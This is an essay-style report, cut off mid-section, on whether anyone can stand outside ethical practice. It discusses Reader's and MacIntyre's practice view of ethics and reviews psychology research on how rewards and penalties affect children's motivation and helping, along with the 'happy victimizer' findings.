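# Can an agent be outside ethical practice? Children, the morally untrained, the neurologically impaired and the wicked

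## Ethical practice and the people outside it

Most adults take another person's pain or need as a reason to do something about it, but babies do not, and neither do some adults who can recite the rules of decent conduct. Moral philosophers have discussed such people since Plato, often to ask whether anyone could prove to them that they ought to care. Developmental and clinical psychologists have studied many of the same groups to find out what they understand and whether anything changes them. This report uses "outsider" to mean an agent who does not treat moral considerations as reasons in their own right.

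If someone can be outside ethics, there must be something to be inside. One view is that ethics is a practice, an activity with its own standards that people learn from one another, roughly as they learn chess or medicine. Soran Reader, a philosopher at Durham University, defended this view in a book about needs. She took the idea of a practice from Alasdair MacIntyre, whose *After Virtue* is a study of how modern societies lost an older way of thinking about character.

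### What a practice is

*The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from MacIntyre (1981), defines a practice as a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity" with standards of excellence that partly define it. In trying to meet those standards, people obtain goods that belong to the activity itself. Over time, the effort extends both their abilities and their idea of what is worth doing. By this definition, chess, physics, history, painting and the making of a family are practices, but tic-tac-toe is not. Football, architecture and farming also qualify, although throwing a football with skill, bricklaying and planting turnips do not.

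People get two kinds of goods from a practice. External goods, such as money and prestige, are attached to the practice only by circumstance, and a person could always get them in some other way. MacIntyre's example is a child who plays chess for candy. Internal goods come only from taking part in that practice or one very like it. In chess, they include a special kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. The two kinds of goods also differ in who benefits. Money that one player wins is not available to another, but when Turner changed how painters paint the sea, everybody who cared about painting was better off.

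MacIntyre holds that people can recognise the goods internal to a practice only by taking part in it, so someone without that experience is not competent to judge them. A beginner therefore has to accept the authority of standards whose point he cannot yet see. For example, a person who starts listening to music and will not admit that he cannot yet judge it will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets. If ethics works like this, an outsider is badly placed to find out what he is missing, and describing it to him may not help much.

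MacIntyre adds that practices cannot flourish without justice, courage and honesty among the people in them. He accepts that great violinists can be vicious. But he thinks such players rely on other people's virtues to keep the practice going, and miss internal goods that even mediocre players may enjoy.

MacIntyre did not intend his account of practices to be a complete account of ethics. It is the first of three stages in his definition of virtue, followed by the narrative of a whole human life and then a moral tradition. He holds that people exercise the virtues in practices of every kind. Reader goes further and treats ethics itself as one practice.

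### Ethics as the practice of meeting needs

Reader (2007), in *Needs and Moral Necessity*, begins from Aristotle's analysis of action. Every action has an agent who does it, a patient (the thing acted on), an act and an end, so each kind of action should have a characteristic kind of agent, patient, act and end. In music, the agent is a musician, the patient a violin or an audience, the act a performance, and the end perhaps an excellent performance or the listeners' pleasure. Even chewing gum fits this analysis, so what counts as a practice depends mostly on MacIntyre's richer criteria.

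Reader argues that the typical agent in ethics is a mature human being who is good at noticing when something needs help and is disposed to give it. The patient is anything that can have needs, considered as something that may need help, much as anything edible is a potential patient of cookery. Patients therefore include far more than people, and her examples include a cat that someone is torturing and an unspoiled forest. The characteristic act is helping, and the end is that things should be all right. She finds the same idea in the Jewish phrase *tikkun olam*, repairing the world.

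The reasons in this practice are needs. A toddler who has fallen into a pond needs someone to pull it out, and an experienced moral agent simply does so. The agent usually feels compassion too, but Reader does not make compassion the test. Someone fully engaged in a practice still takes its reasons as reasons on days when he lacks the feelings that usually accompany them.

On Reader's view, meeting a need is not enough to make an act ethical either. She mentions the technicians at a British centre for animal experiments, who look after the animals because the experiment requires them to be in good condition. These are not ethical acts, she thinks, because the technicians meet the animals' needs only as a means to the inquiry.

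She then checks ethics against MacIntyre's criteria. It has standards that people learn from experienced practitioners, some explicit, like the Golden Rule, and some homely, like "look after those near to you". It has institutions, such as charities, hospices and national health services, that bring in money and other external goods. It also calls for the virtues. These points seem right, but her case is weaker on internal goods. She lists saved babies and protected cats, and says that these could not exist without the practice. But the toddler is just as safe if the man who pulls it out of the pond is hoping for a reward. He cannot, however, get the goods of conscience that way. These are also on her list, and by them she means the particular experience of having really helped to make things all right. So an outsider who behaves well can give people in need nearly everything they require.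 The loss is mostly his own, though it is unclear whether he would still help if nobody offered a reward.

### Reader's list of outsiders

Reader gives her list in reply to critics who fear that the practice view makes amoralism a real option. She agrees that it does, and says that in fact "there are agents who are outside ethical practice".

On her account, the people outside ethical practice include the untrained, who are children and people who grew up under stress or without moral education. She also includes people she calls naturally defective, whose "physiological or chemical faults" leave them unable to see needs as constraining them or to set their own desires aside. Others are outside because of injury or trauma, such as victims of violence or torture. The wicked are outside because they set some other practice, such as scientific inquiry, above ethics, or because they seek harm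 and destruction for their own sake. She also includes people who are "merely stressed, distracted or tempted".

It is hard to believe that this last group, ordinary adults under stress or temptation, belongs with the rest. A tired chess player who leaves his queen undefended is still playing chess, though badly by standards he accepts, and he will wince when he notices. Similarly, a commuter who hurries past someone who has fallen on the stairs knows that the fall mattered and may be ashamed by the evening. He needs sleep or a reminder, and nobody has to bribe him into ethics or show him the point of it. Reader presumably includes him because stress and temptation can stop ordinary adults from identifying moral demands correctly, and while that lasts he does lack something a moral agent has. Still, he looks much more like a practitioner who lapses than like someone who never took part in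 the practice. The line is not perfectly sharp, since Reader also says that stress can make mature agents lose the ability to recognise moral reasons, and years of it might turn a practitioner into an outsider.

Reader thinks that any scientist has to be fairly insensitive to moral reasons while he is working, or the work would never get done. So shutting those reasons out for an afternoon cannot make a scientist wicked. The wicked scientist is presumably one who would not stop his experiment for any need, however grave.

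### Rewards first, then seeing the point

An outsider may ask blankly why he should resist the urge to torture the cat. Reader does not think anyone can argue him into resisting it. She follows Wittgenstein in denying that there could be a knock-down argument for this, and adds that even if there were one, it would not move the outsider.

She proposes instead that other people first use external goods (rewards or penalties) to get him to act in accordance with the standards of ethics. At this stage he conforms but is not yet fully engaged. He practises ethics only when he "cottons on", meaning that he sees the point as practitioners do and protects the cat for its own sake.

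The account needs rewards and penalties because, if people can recognise internal goods only from inside a practice, something an outsider already wants has to bring him in. Reader does not explain how he then comes to see the point of the practice. Nor does MacIntyre explain this for his chess-playing child, of whom he writes that "so we may hope, there will come a time" when the child finds reasons to play in the game itself. Rewards may give people the experience from which they come to see the point, or they may teach people that helping is something one does for pay. Philosophy cannot settle which of these happens, and the answer may differ between a five-year-old and a man with a brain injury.

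### Four ways to be outside

Reader sorts her outsiders mostly by how they came to be there. Anyone who wants to know what might bring them in would do better to sort them by what they lack:

1. An agent may lack the concepts. He does not grasp that another's need could be a reason at all, as an infant does not.
2. He may have the concepts without being moved. He can tell you that hurting the cat is wrong, and it is all the same to him.
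3. He may be moved without having self-control. The cat's pain bothers him, and he cannot stop himself.
4. He may understand and refuse. He knows what practitioners see in helping and chooses to have none of it.

These distinctions cut across Reader's groups. Her naturally defective group already includes some people who cannot see needs as constraining them and others who can but lack control. Two people with head injuries need not have lost the same capacity.

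Her two steps also fit some of these people better than others. The story about cottoning on suits someone who lacks the concepts, and perhaps someone who has them and feels nothing. It does not suit the person without self-control, because he has already seen the point. He is hardly an outsider, since he does treat the cat's pain as a reason. He differs from the tired commuter in that he fails persistently, not just on a bad day. A penalty might strengthen his will, but he would learn nothing from it. Penalties may also restrain the person who refuses, but it is then unclear what he has left to cotton on to, unless his refusal shows that he never properly understood. Reader leans towards that view. She lists the wicked as a plain matter of fact, yet she calls the idea of a fully rational, socially integrated person who freely opts out of ethics "oxymoronic". Philosophers still disagree about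 whether such a person could exist.

"Amoral" and "immoral" differ in a related way. An amoral agent is indifferent to moral considerations, while an immoral agent acts against them. A baby is amoral, but nobody would call it immoral. A man who tells a lie he knows will hurt his sister, even though he minds hurting her, is immoral but not amoral.

Philosophers also speak of "the amoralist". Sometimes they mean anybody who is indifferent to morality, but in one debate they mean a narrower figure, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments and remains utterly indifferent. Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings at least some motivation to act on it. Motivational externalism is the view that it does so only if the person also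 has a suitable desire, such as a desire to be moral. Internalists accept that other desires can override moral motivation and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. When none of these explains the amoralist's indifference, they say that he does not mean what he says, like an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge that what he did was "wrong" because he wants a shorter sentence. Externalists reply that a person can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and still not care.

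The encyclopedia describes a case that fits neither side's picture of the amoralist well. A woman spends twenty years helping the sick and the poor because she judges that she ought to. Then she decides that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to go on, but she no longer feels moved to. She is not ill or depressed, and she still knows what "ought" means. On the fourfold list, she has the concepts without being moved, at least for this one duty, but it would be strange to say that she has never seen the point of ethics. Some internalists respond by loosening their thesis so that a judgment may count as moral if related judgments, including the person's own earlier ones, came with motivation.

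The word "internal" is used here in four senses that are easy to confuse. Internal goods are goods that a person can have only by taking part in a given practice. A person has internal moral motivation when the moral consideration itself moves him, for instance the cat's pain rather than the fine for hurting it. Motivational internalism is a thesis about how sincere moral judgment is connected to motivation. Internal reasons, in Bernard Williams's sense, are reasons that an agent could reach by sound deliberation from motives he already has. Someone can accept one of these without the others. The externalist Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, for example, allows that a good person will often respond directly to another's need for comfort. She therefore accepts internal moral motivation while rejecting motivational internalism.

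### Whether ethics is one practice

The American philosopher James Wallace also explains moral norms through practices, but he denies that ethics is itself a practice. In *Ethical Norms, Particular Cases* (1996), he describes practices as areas of practical knowledge, such as navigation and agriculture, that serve specific needs and interests. On his view, ethics has no such specific purpose. It governs everything people do, and what they call morality is a "hodge-podge" of ways of acting that arose from many problems in many activities. He is willing to treat rationality as a practice, however, because he thinks its norms guide one particular activity, inquiry.

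Reader thinks he has this the wrong way round. People reason about means and ends even when they are not inquiring into anything, so rationality is if anything more scattered than ethics. Varied activities can also belong to a single practice. An ornithologist and a quantum physicist may do nothing alike from one week to the next, but both are doing science. She also rejects the suggestion that ethics is a way of doing other things. A chess player who leaves the board to help a spectator in trouble has stopped playing chess and started practising ethics.

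That is persuasive about the spectator, but less so about the player who stays in his seat and does not cheat. On MacIntyre's account, which Reader accepts, justice and honesty are necessary parts of any practice, so this player seems to exercise a virtue just by playing properly, without switching to another practice. Wallace has a point here, and it affects what counts as being an outsider. If ethics is a single practice, it has one point, and an outsider is someone who has not seen it. If Wallace is right, there may be no single point to see. His later book *Norms and Practices*, as a review in *Choice* (2010) summarises it, holds that people learn ethical norms alongside the other norms of family life, medicine or soldiering. A man could then be scrupulous as a doctor but outside ethical practice at home. Reader could reply that this man is a practitioner who often lapses, but that reply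 looks strained if he never once treats his children's needs as reasons.

### Whether it is optional

If ethics is a practice like chess, with norms that depend on social and historical support, then taking part in it starts to seem optional, as playing chess is.

Reader answers partly that ethics has a great deal of history and expertise behind it, and the more of these a practice has, the more its participants must defer to its standards. She finds it hard to imagine a viable human society without ethics, or without parenting or work. She adds that ethical practice is guided by needs, which exist whatever anyone thinks of them. In this respect needs are like the stars that navigators steer by, and unlike the rules of chess, which people invented. But navigators choose where they want to go, whereas in ethics the patient's need determines the end as well. A practice that failed to meet needs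 would not be an ethical one, whatever its society called it.

This gives her a basis for criticising another culture's practices, which Wallace has trouble providing. Daniel Groll (2009), reviewing *Norms and Practices*, takes Wallace to hold that ethical norms have no authority apart from their place in practices that matter to us. To explain how one culture can criticise another, Wallace appeals to norms that all communities share, such as prohibitions on murder and deceit, and he explains those by what any communal life requires. Groll objects that this looks very much like a standard independent of practices, which Wallace wanted to do without. Reader relies on such a standard openly, because needs do not depend on anybody's customs.

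But neither of her answers gives a particular person a reason to take part. A society may need ethics even if one of its members lives happily without it. And someone can agree that navigators steer by the stars without wanting to go to sea. Reader admits that ethics is in a sense contingent, and that amoralism remains a possibility that "no amount of philosophical ingenuity can exorcise". This seems right, and it explains why she turns to rewards and training where other philosophers look for a proof.

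The comparison with chess is misleading in one way, though. Someone who never takes up chess is not a bad chess player, but Reader says that someone who ignores a clear need in front of him shows himself to be seriously morally defective, and she makes no exception for people who never took up ethical practice. Groll notes something similar about mathematics, whose norms still govern people who do it badly. So the outsider is outside only in the sense that ethical reasons do not move him, and practitioners can still judge his actions by their standards. On Reader's account, his needs also give practitioners a reason to help him, whether or not he would ever help them.

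## A child paid to play chess, and what rewards do to motives

If nobody can argue an outsider into ethics, Reader suggests starting him off with rewards or penalties instead, in the hope that he comes to see the point. MacIntyre's chess-playing child is a small-scale example of the same idea. Psychologists have been testing similar arrangements since the 1970s, and some of their results suggest that starting with a reward can do harm.

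### The offer

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre imagines a highly intelligent seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn chess, but who wants candy and has few ways of getting it. An adult offers him 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth whenever he wins. The adult promises to play so that winning is difficult but not impossible. The child accepts, and he plays to win.

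While candy is the child's only reason to play, he has a reason to win by any means available. Suppose the adult goes to answer the door and the child could slide a bishop to a better square. Cheating would win him the same candy with less effort, so he has "no reason not to cheat and every reason to cheat", provided he can get away with it. Offering more candy would not help, because it would also make cheating more attractive, and supervision would help only while it lasted.

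MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find new reasons to play in the internal goods of chess. The child would then want to get better at whatever the game demands, and not just to win a particular game. If he cheated at that point, he would defeat himself, because sliding the bishop skips the problem instead of solving it and so brings him none of those goods.

This shows less fairness than it seems to. The child has stopped cheating because he would lose something he wants, and he may care no more about his opponent than before. That hardly matters in chess. But the equivalent person in ethics would leave the cat alone so as not to miss the goods of conscience, whereas Reader wants him to protect the cat for its own sake. So even if everything goes as MacIntyre hopes, the child has made only part of the change Reader has in mind.

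### The missing step

MacIntyre doesn't explain how a child who plays for candy comes to love the game, but for chess it is easy enough to guess. The child plays thirty games for candy, and in the thirty-first he sees a trap before the adult does and enjoys it. He also learns quickly when he has misjudged a position, because he loses a piece.

The gap is harder to fill for ethics. In MacIntyre's later, more detailed account of moral learning, the learner first follows rules that a respected teacher gives him, in fairly simple situations. He acts, reflects on how it went, and gradually works out what justice requires in situations that the rules do not cover. Vokey (2001), in *MacIntyre and the Catch-22 of Aristotelian Moral Education*, objects that the learner can correct his principles in this way only if he can already tell which of his actions were just. Ethics has no equivalent of losing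 a piece in chess, which shows a player that he has made a mistake. How people get beyond following rules is, in Vokey's words, an "unexplored mystery" in MacIntyre's work.

Vokey, drawing on Aristotle, suggests that people recognise a fine act partly by finding it appealing to do or see, and by feeling that it ought to be done. He admits that this does not break the circle, since only people of good character can trust what they find appealing. Agnes Callard has since given a fuller account of how people acquire values they do not yet hold, but MacIntyre offers no comparable account.

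Vokey's objection is strong for hard cases and weaker for easy ones. Someone who helps a stranger up from the pavement can see for himself that she is standing, but he does not learn from this alone why that should matter to him, which is what an outsider does not understand.

### What should happen when the candy stops

If the child really has changed, he should keep playing after the candy stops, and he should play fairly when nobody is watching. Both are worth checking, because a child who keeps playing but cheats may just enjoy beating people, and one who plays fairly only under supervision may be afraid of a scolding.

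Or the child may stop playing when the payments stop. If he liked the game a little at the start, he might even end up liking it less.

Psychologists distinguish intrinsic motivation, doing something out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity, from extrinsic motivation, doing it for a separate result. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a retrospective on the psychologist Edward Deci, traces the distinction to a problem for behaviourists. They explained behaviour by external reinforcement, but play and exploration seemed to occur without any.

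Intrinsic motivation is not quite what MacIntyre or Reader had in mind. *Missing the point?* (2026) lists excellent portraits and the good of living a painter's life as internal goods of portrait painting, another of MacIntyre's examples. A four-year-old can enjoy splashing paint about without achieving either, and a man who pulls a toddler out of a pond need not enjoy it. Experiments on enjoyment therefore provide only indirect evidence about moral motives, and experiments on helping are more useful.

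### Paying people for what they already like

Deci (1971) had 24 students assemble block puzzles over three sessions. In the middle session, he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In every session, he left the students alone for eight minutes, free to read magazines or continue with the puzzles. Once the money stopped, the paid students spent less of this time on puzzles than they had in the first session, while the others spent slightly more. The difference was borderline statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself.

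Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) got a clearer result with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some of the children agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest received nothing. A week or two later, teachers put the pens out during free play and offered no certificate. The children who had drawn for a certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had received a surprise certificate.

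The surprise certificate did no harm, so the damage seems to come from drawing to get a reward. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. A person who has an obvious external reason for doing something concludes that this is why he does it. MacIntyre's candy carries this risk because he tells the child the terms beforehand.

Psychologists then spent years arguing about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do no overall harm to intrinsic motivation. They found one exception, which was a tangible reward that people expect and get simply for doing the task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan objected that this analysis mixed interesting tasks with dull ones. People who find a task dull have no interest in it to lose, so counting them hides the loss among people who find the task interesting.

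Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) analyzed 128 experiments to see how rewards affected the time people spent on an activity once they were free to stop. Rewards for taking part lowered this time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing the task by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. A drop of 0.40 means that about two thirds of the unrewarded people kept going longer than the average rewarded person. Praise raised the time by 0.33. Tangible rewards tended to lower it more for children than for college students, and praise tended to raise it less for children.

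Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce (2001) replied with a larger analysis that separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They still denied that rewards do general harm, but they too found that motivation for interesting tasks fell when the reward was tangible, expected and only loosely tied to how well people did. When the task was dull, rewards led people to choose to do more of it later. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest (one of Cameron's refers to "the myth"). MacIntyre's weekly candy for turning up is a reward for taking part, and his extra candy for winning is a reward for doing well. For a child who already liked chess, the candy for turning up would probably do more harm.

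A reward does not always drive out other motives, and a child can want the candy while also liking the game. Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) combined 183 studies of performance at school, at work and elsewhere, and found that intrinsic motivation still predicted how well people did when incentives were on offer, though less strongly when the incentive depended directly on performance. But their analysis covered performance, not what people do after the incentive ends, so it does not contradict the findings about drawing and puzzles.

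### Toddlers who got a toy for helping

Drawing is not a moral activity. Warneken and Tomasello's *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008) describes the experiment closest to Reader's proposal, carried out with German children. An experimenter sat at a desk, dropped a pen or a paper ball, and reached for it without success. A child could help by picking it up and handing it to her.

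The experimenter responded to help in one of three ways. She gave some children a cube that made an attractive jingling noise when they dropped it into a machine, and told them, "For this, you get a cube." She thanked and praised others. With the rest, she took the object and carried on without a word. Once a child had helped five times, a second phase began, with nine more chances to help but no cubes or praise. The experimenters had also put a musical toy with lights in the opposite corner, so a child usually had to stop playing to help.

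Children who had received no response in the first phase helped on 89 per cent of these occasions, those who had received praise on 81 per cent, and those who had received cubes on only 53 per cent. Each group had just 12 children, but the cube group's difference from each of the other two was statistically significant.

The rewarded children still left the musical toy about half the time to help somebody who gave them nothing, and only two of the twelve stopped helping altogether. A less worrying explanation for the drop is that the children may have been disappointed that the cubes had stopped, since the second phase followed the first in the same session. Lepper and his colleagues waited a week or more, so disappointment is a less likely explanation for the drawing result.

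Other experiments had similar results. Warneken and Tomasello cite work by Richard Fabes and colleagues (1989) in which rewards reduced later helping among children aged 6 to 12. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) gave some children material rewards for sharing equally, praised others and responded neutrally to the rest. They then gave all 96 children chances to even out an unfair division by giving up some of their own goods. The children shared less after a material reward than after praise or a neutral response, whether they had worked together for the goods, got them by luck or been given the power to divide them.

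A replication of the toddler experiment with four-year-olds is harder to interpret. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, reports that none of the rewarded children stopped helping when the rewards ended, and presents this as consistent with the original result. But the original effect was mostly that children helped less often, and only two stopped entirely. Zapata's finding therefore does not confirm that rewards undermine helping. The effect may be weaker at age four, or the tasks may have been so easy that everyone kept helping.

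None of these experiments shows what children do when they think nobody is watching. For children who have not been paid, *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers help whether or not anyone watches or thanks them. They even help someone who is facing away and does not know she needs it. Preschoolers and adults, however, are sensitive to an audience. This is almost the reverse of MacIntyre's story, in which the child starts with external reasons and acquires internal ones. Many children seem to start by helping freely and learn later that helping brings rewards.

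### Forbidden toys and late parents

Reader's proposal includes penalties as well as rewards, and a smaller penalty may also change a child's motives more than a larger one. In an experiment at a Harvard preschool, 22 children of about four rated several toys. The experimenter then forbade each child to play with one of them, using either a mild or a severe threat, and left the room. The textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* reports that none of the children played with the forbidden toy. When they rated the toys again, the children who had heard the mild threat liked the forbidden toy less than they had before, and significantly less than the children who had heard the severe threat did.

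The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. A child who has heard a severe threat knows why he is leaving the toy alone, but a child who has heard only a mild one has to find another reason, and he may decide that the toy isn't very good.

Freedman (1965), in *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested whether this would last. He told boys not to play with a very desirable toy, again under a mild or severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, those who had resisted got another chance to play with it, without the threat. At least two thirds of the severely threatened boys then played with the toy, compared with only about a third of the mildly threatened boys. Boys who had heard the same threats while the experimenter stayed in the room showed no such gap. So the mild threat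 seems to have worked only when a boy had to resist the toy by himself.

This is close to what MacIntyre's example requires, since the boys kept to the rule after the pressure had gone. It also fits psychologists' advice on parental discipline and early conscience, which is to use just enough pressure to get the child to comply. But there was nothing wrong with playing with the toy, so the prohibition had no point for the boys to see. The same method would presumably have worked for almost any rule, including a bad one. So a person can keep to a rule without a reward or a threat and still not have seen any reason for it.

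David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested the theory behind these experiments by repeating, in 39 laboratories, a standard dissonance experiment in which students write an essay against their own opinions. According to the theory, students who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds more than those who felt they had no choice, but they did not. Although the participants were adults and the study did not involve forbidden toys, the result gives some reason to doubt the explanation. A preschool experiment with 22 children is also weak support for a theory of moral education.

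The best-known experiment on penalties involved adults. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then roughly three dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled over the following weeks. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept arriving late at the higher rate. There was no similar rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

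A natural reading is that parents had felt some obligation to the teacher, that the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy, and that removing the fine did not restore the obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini also consider a simpler explanation, that parents may not have known at first what would happen if they were late too often, and learned from the small fine that the consequences would not be very bad. If so, the fine changed what parents feared more than what they cared about. A fine of 500 shekels would surely have made them punctual, but it probably wouldn't have made them more considerate.

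Behavioral Scientist's *Infans economicus* uses the toddler experiment to support a general claim that incentives are no substitute for ethical commitments and concern for others. That seems right about people who already have some concern, as the Haifa parents and the children who picked up the pen presumably did. An outsider by definition has no such concern, so an incentive can't undermine it.

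### From obeying a rule to holding it

Deci and Ryan built on the reward experiments to develop self-determination theory, which is partly about what they call internalisation, the process by which people come to hold as their own a standard they first kept for external reasons. Ryan and Deci (2000) distinguish four forms of extrinsic motivation, which differ in how far a person has made the reason for acting his own.

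Under *external regulation*, the child plays chess for candy or to avoid a scolding. Under *introjected regulation*, he plays because he would feel guilty or ashamed if he did not. He puts the pressure on himself, but he does not really agree with it. Under *identified regulation*, he thinks chess is worth learning, even on days when he would rather be outside. Under *integrated regulation*, this judgment fits with the other things he cares about, and he thinks of himself as a chess player.

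Ryan and Deci class even integrated regulation as extrinsic, because the person still acts for something other than the pleasure of the activity. This classification suits ethics well. Sitting up all night with a sick child is rarely enjoyable, and a parent who does it wholeheartedly is a better model of moral motivation than a toddler who likes handing back pens. Reader's "cottoning on" is probably closer to identified or integrated regulation than to intrinsic motivation, but it is not the same as either, since a person might identify with a rule because keeping it makes him the sort of man he wants to be, and still not be moved by the cat.

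Introjection also undermines one of the tests derived from MacIntyre's example. Somebody who behaves well out of guilt will do so even when nobody is watching, so good conduct in private does not prove that he sees the point of it. His response to a convenient excuse might reveal more. If the trains stop running, a man who visits his lonely mother only to avoid feeling guilty will be relieved, while one who visits because she is lonely will find another way to keep her company, such as telephoning.

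Ryan and Deci say that a person can start at any of the four forms and can move back as well as forward. Joshua Howard, Marylène Gagné and Julien Bureau (2017) combined 486 samples, covering more than 205,000 people, and found that answers to motivation questionnaires fall roughly in the order the theory predicts. This supports the ordering, but it does not show that people pass from one form to the next, because the study mostly compares different motives at a single time.

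On this theory, people are more likely to internalise what others ask of them when they feel competent at it, connected to the people asking, and able to exercise some choice. Deci, Haleh Eghrari, Brian Patrick and Dean Leone (1994) tested some of this with a deliberately boring task, pressing a key whenever a light appeared on a screen. They varied whether the experimenter gave a sensible reason for the task, whether he admitted that it was dull, and whether he spoke of choice or of what participants had to do. The more of these supports people had, the more they went on with the task once they were free to stop. Those who carried on with little support tended not to enjoy or value the task, which looks like introjection.

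This part of the psychology comes closest to filling MacIntyre's gap. It suggests that the candy matters less than who gives it and what that person says about the game. But an explanation helps only if it relates to something the learner already cares about, and a sense of connection helps only if the learner can form one.

### Paying someone who has no interest

MacIntyre's child has no particular desire to learn chess, unlike the children in the drawing experiment, whom Lepper and his colleagues chose because they liked to draw. Warneken and Tomasello also selected their participants, leaving ten toddlers out of the second phase of their experiment. Five of these moved freely about the room but never helped, and the other five helped fewer than the required five times. Some may only have been shy, but if any of the toddlers were outsiders to ethical practice, they were among those ten,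 and nobody found out how the cubes would have affected them over time.

Warneken and Tomasello themselves say that material rewards might have positive effects on a child whose inclination to help is very low. The undermining effect cannot settle the question, because it is a loss of interest and so requires some interest to begin with. For someone who has none, the useful comparison is between what he does after the rewards end and what he would have done if nobody had ever offered them.

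The two sides in the dispute over rewards differ somewhat on dull tasks. Cameron, Banko and Pierce found that people rewarded for such tasks later chose to do more of them. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found no reliable increase or decrease.

Experiments outside the laboratory are more encouraging. In a study of 422 children aged four to six, Lucy Cooke and colleagues (2011) had children taste a vegetable they did not much like, on twelve days. Some got a sticker for each taste, some got praise, and others got neither. Children in all three groups came to like the vegetable more. Three months later, the children given stickers or praise were still eating more of it than children who had not taken part in the tastings.

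Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2009) paid students to go to a gym eight times in a month. Attendance stayed higher after the payments ended, and all of the increase came from students who had not gone regularly before. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015) ran a similar experiment and found that new gym-goers also formed a habit, but much of it had disappeared after the winter holiday.

The vegetable case is the best available evidence that MacIntyre's hope is reasonable. A sticker gets the child to taste the pepper, and after enough mouthfuls he finds that he likes it. The reward leads him to try something he can enjoy, but it doesn't itself produce the liking. Candy might similarly get a clever child to discover that chess is interesting.

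Whether ethics works like this depends on whether the person has something like a sense of taste. Most children do, and MacIntyre's example is a poor guide to them, because they are already helping at 20 months and rewarding them may only get in the way. The example better fits a child who seldom helps but is glad when he sees that he has made someone feel better, since a few stickers could get him to notice. Clinicians who treat callous children also use rewards, but some of those children may feel nothing however often they see another person's relief. If so, the stickers will still get them to behave well, but, as with the candy, they will have every reason to cheat.

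## Four-year-olds who know stealing is wrong and expect the thief to be happy

Reader counts children among the untrained, who are outside ethical practice. The toddlers who left a musical toy to hand back a pen are a difficulty for her view, because they needed no reward. But another finding seems to support her. A typical four-year-old says that stealing sweets is wrong, and also that the thief feels good afterwards. Psychologists call this the "happy victimizer" phenomenon and have disagreed for more than thirty years about what it means.

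### The thief and the sweets

Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian published the first systematic study of the phenomenon in 1988. *Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes the procedure. Children aged four, six and eight heard about a child who was thinking of taking another child's sweets while the owner was away. The experimenter asked whether the child in the story was allowed to take them, to check that the children knew the rule. The child then took the sweets in one version of the story and left them alone in another, and the experimenter asked how he felt.

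Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (2020), in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood*, report that 74 per cent of the four-year-olds expected the wrongdoer to feel good, compared with 40 per cent of the six-year-olds and 10 per cent of the eight-year-olds. They illustrate these figures with a story about a child who pushes another off a swing. However, according to Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, only four- and five-year-olds heard that story, so the figures presumably come from the stories about theft.

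The swing story came from a second experiment, and a third compared deliberate harm with accidents. In both, children of about five again expected a successful wrongdoer to feel good, but they expected a bystander who saw a child get hurt to feel sorry for the victim. So they knew that another person's pain can make someone feel bad, but did not apply this to a person who had wanted to cause it.

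To check whether young children just give the first answer that occurs to them, William Arsenio and Rita Kramer (1992) kept asking whether the wrongdoer might feel anything else. *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer Phenomenon* (Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol 2008) reports that after this questioning 66 per cent of six-year-olds and 88 per cent of eight-year-olds mentioned a bad feeling as well. Most four-year-olds still said the wrongdoer was happy, even after the experimenter pointed out how sad the victim was.

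### Indifference or a prediction

Nunner-Winkler took this to mean that children learn morality in two steps. They first learn that the rules exist, and can even give reasons for them, but they only later come to feel bound by them. On this reading, a four-year-old knows that stealing is wrong the way a tourist knows that the locals take off their shoes indoors. He has ethical concepts but isn't moved by them, which is the second of the four ways of being outside ethical practice.

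Keller, Lourenço and colleagues (2003), in *The multifaceted phenomenon of 'happy victimizers'*, point out that the experimenters had asked how the thief feels, not how he ought to feel. A child who thinks thieves enjoy stolen chocolate may still disapprove of them. To test this, Keller and colleagues told German and Portuguese children, aged five to six and eight to nine, about one child who stole a chocolate bar and another who broke a promise to play table tennis. Almost all the children (97 per cent) said the act was not right. Only 48 per cent expected the wrongdoer to feel bad, but 76 per cent said they would feel bad if they had done it themselves.

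The children also said whether the wrongdoer was right to feel as he did. Among the younger German children, 61 per cent said that he would feel happy and that this was not right, and none said that he would feel happy and be right to. The younger Portuguese children were more divided, with 39 per cent accepting his happiness and 33 per cent not accepting it. Those who accepted it still called him a bad person.

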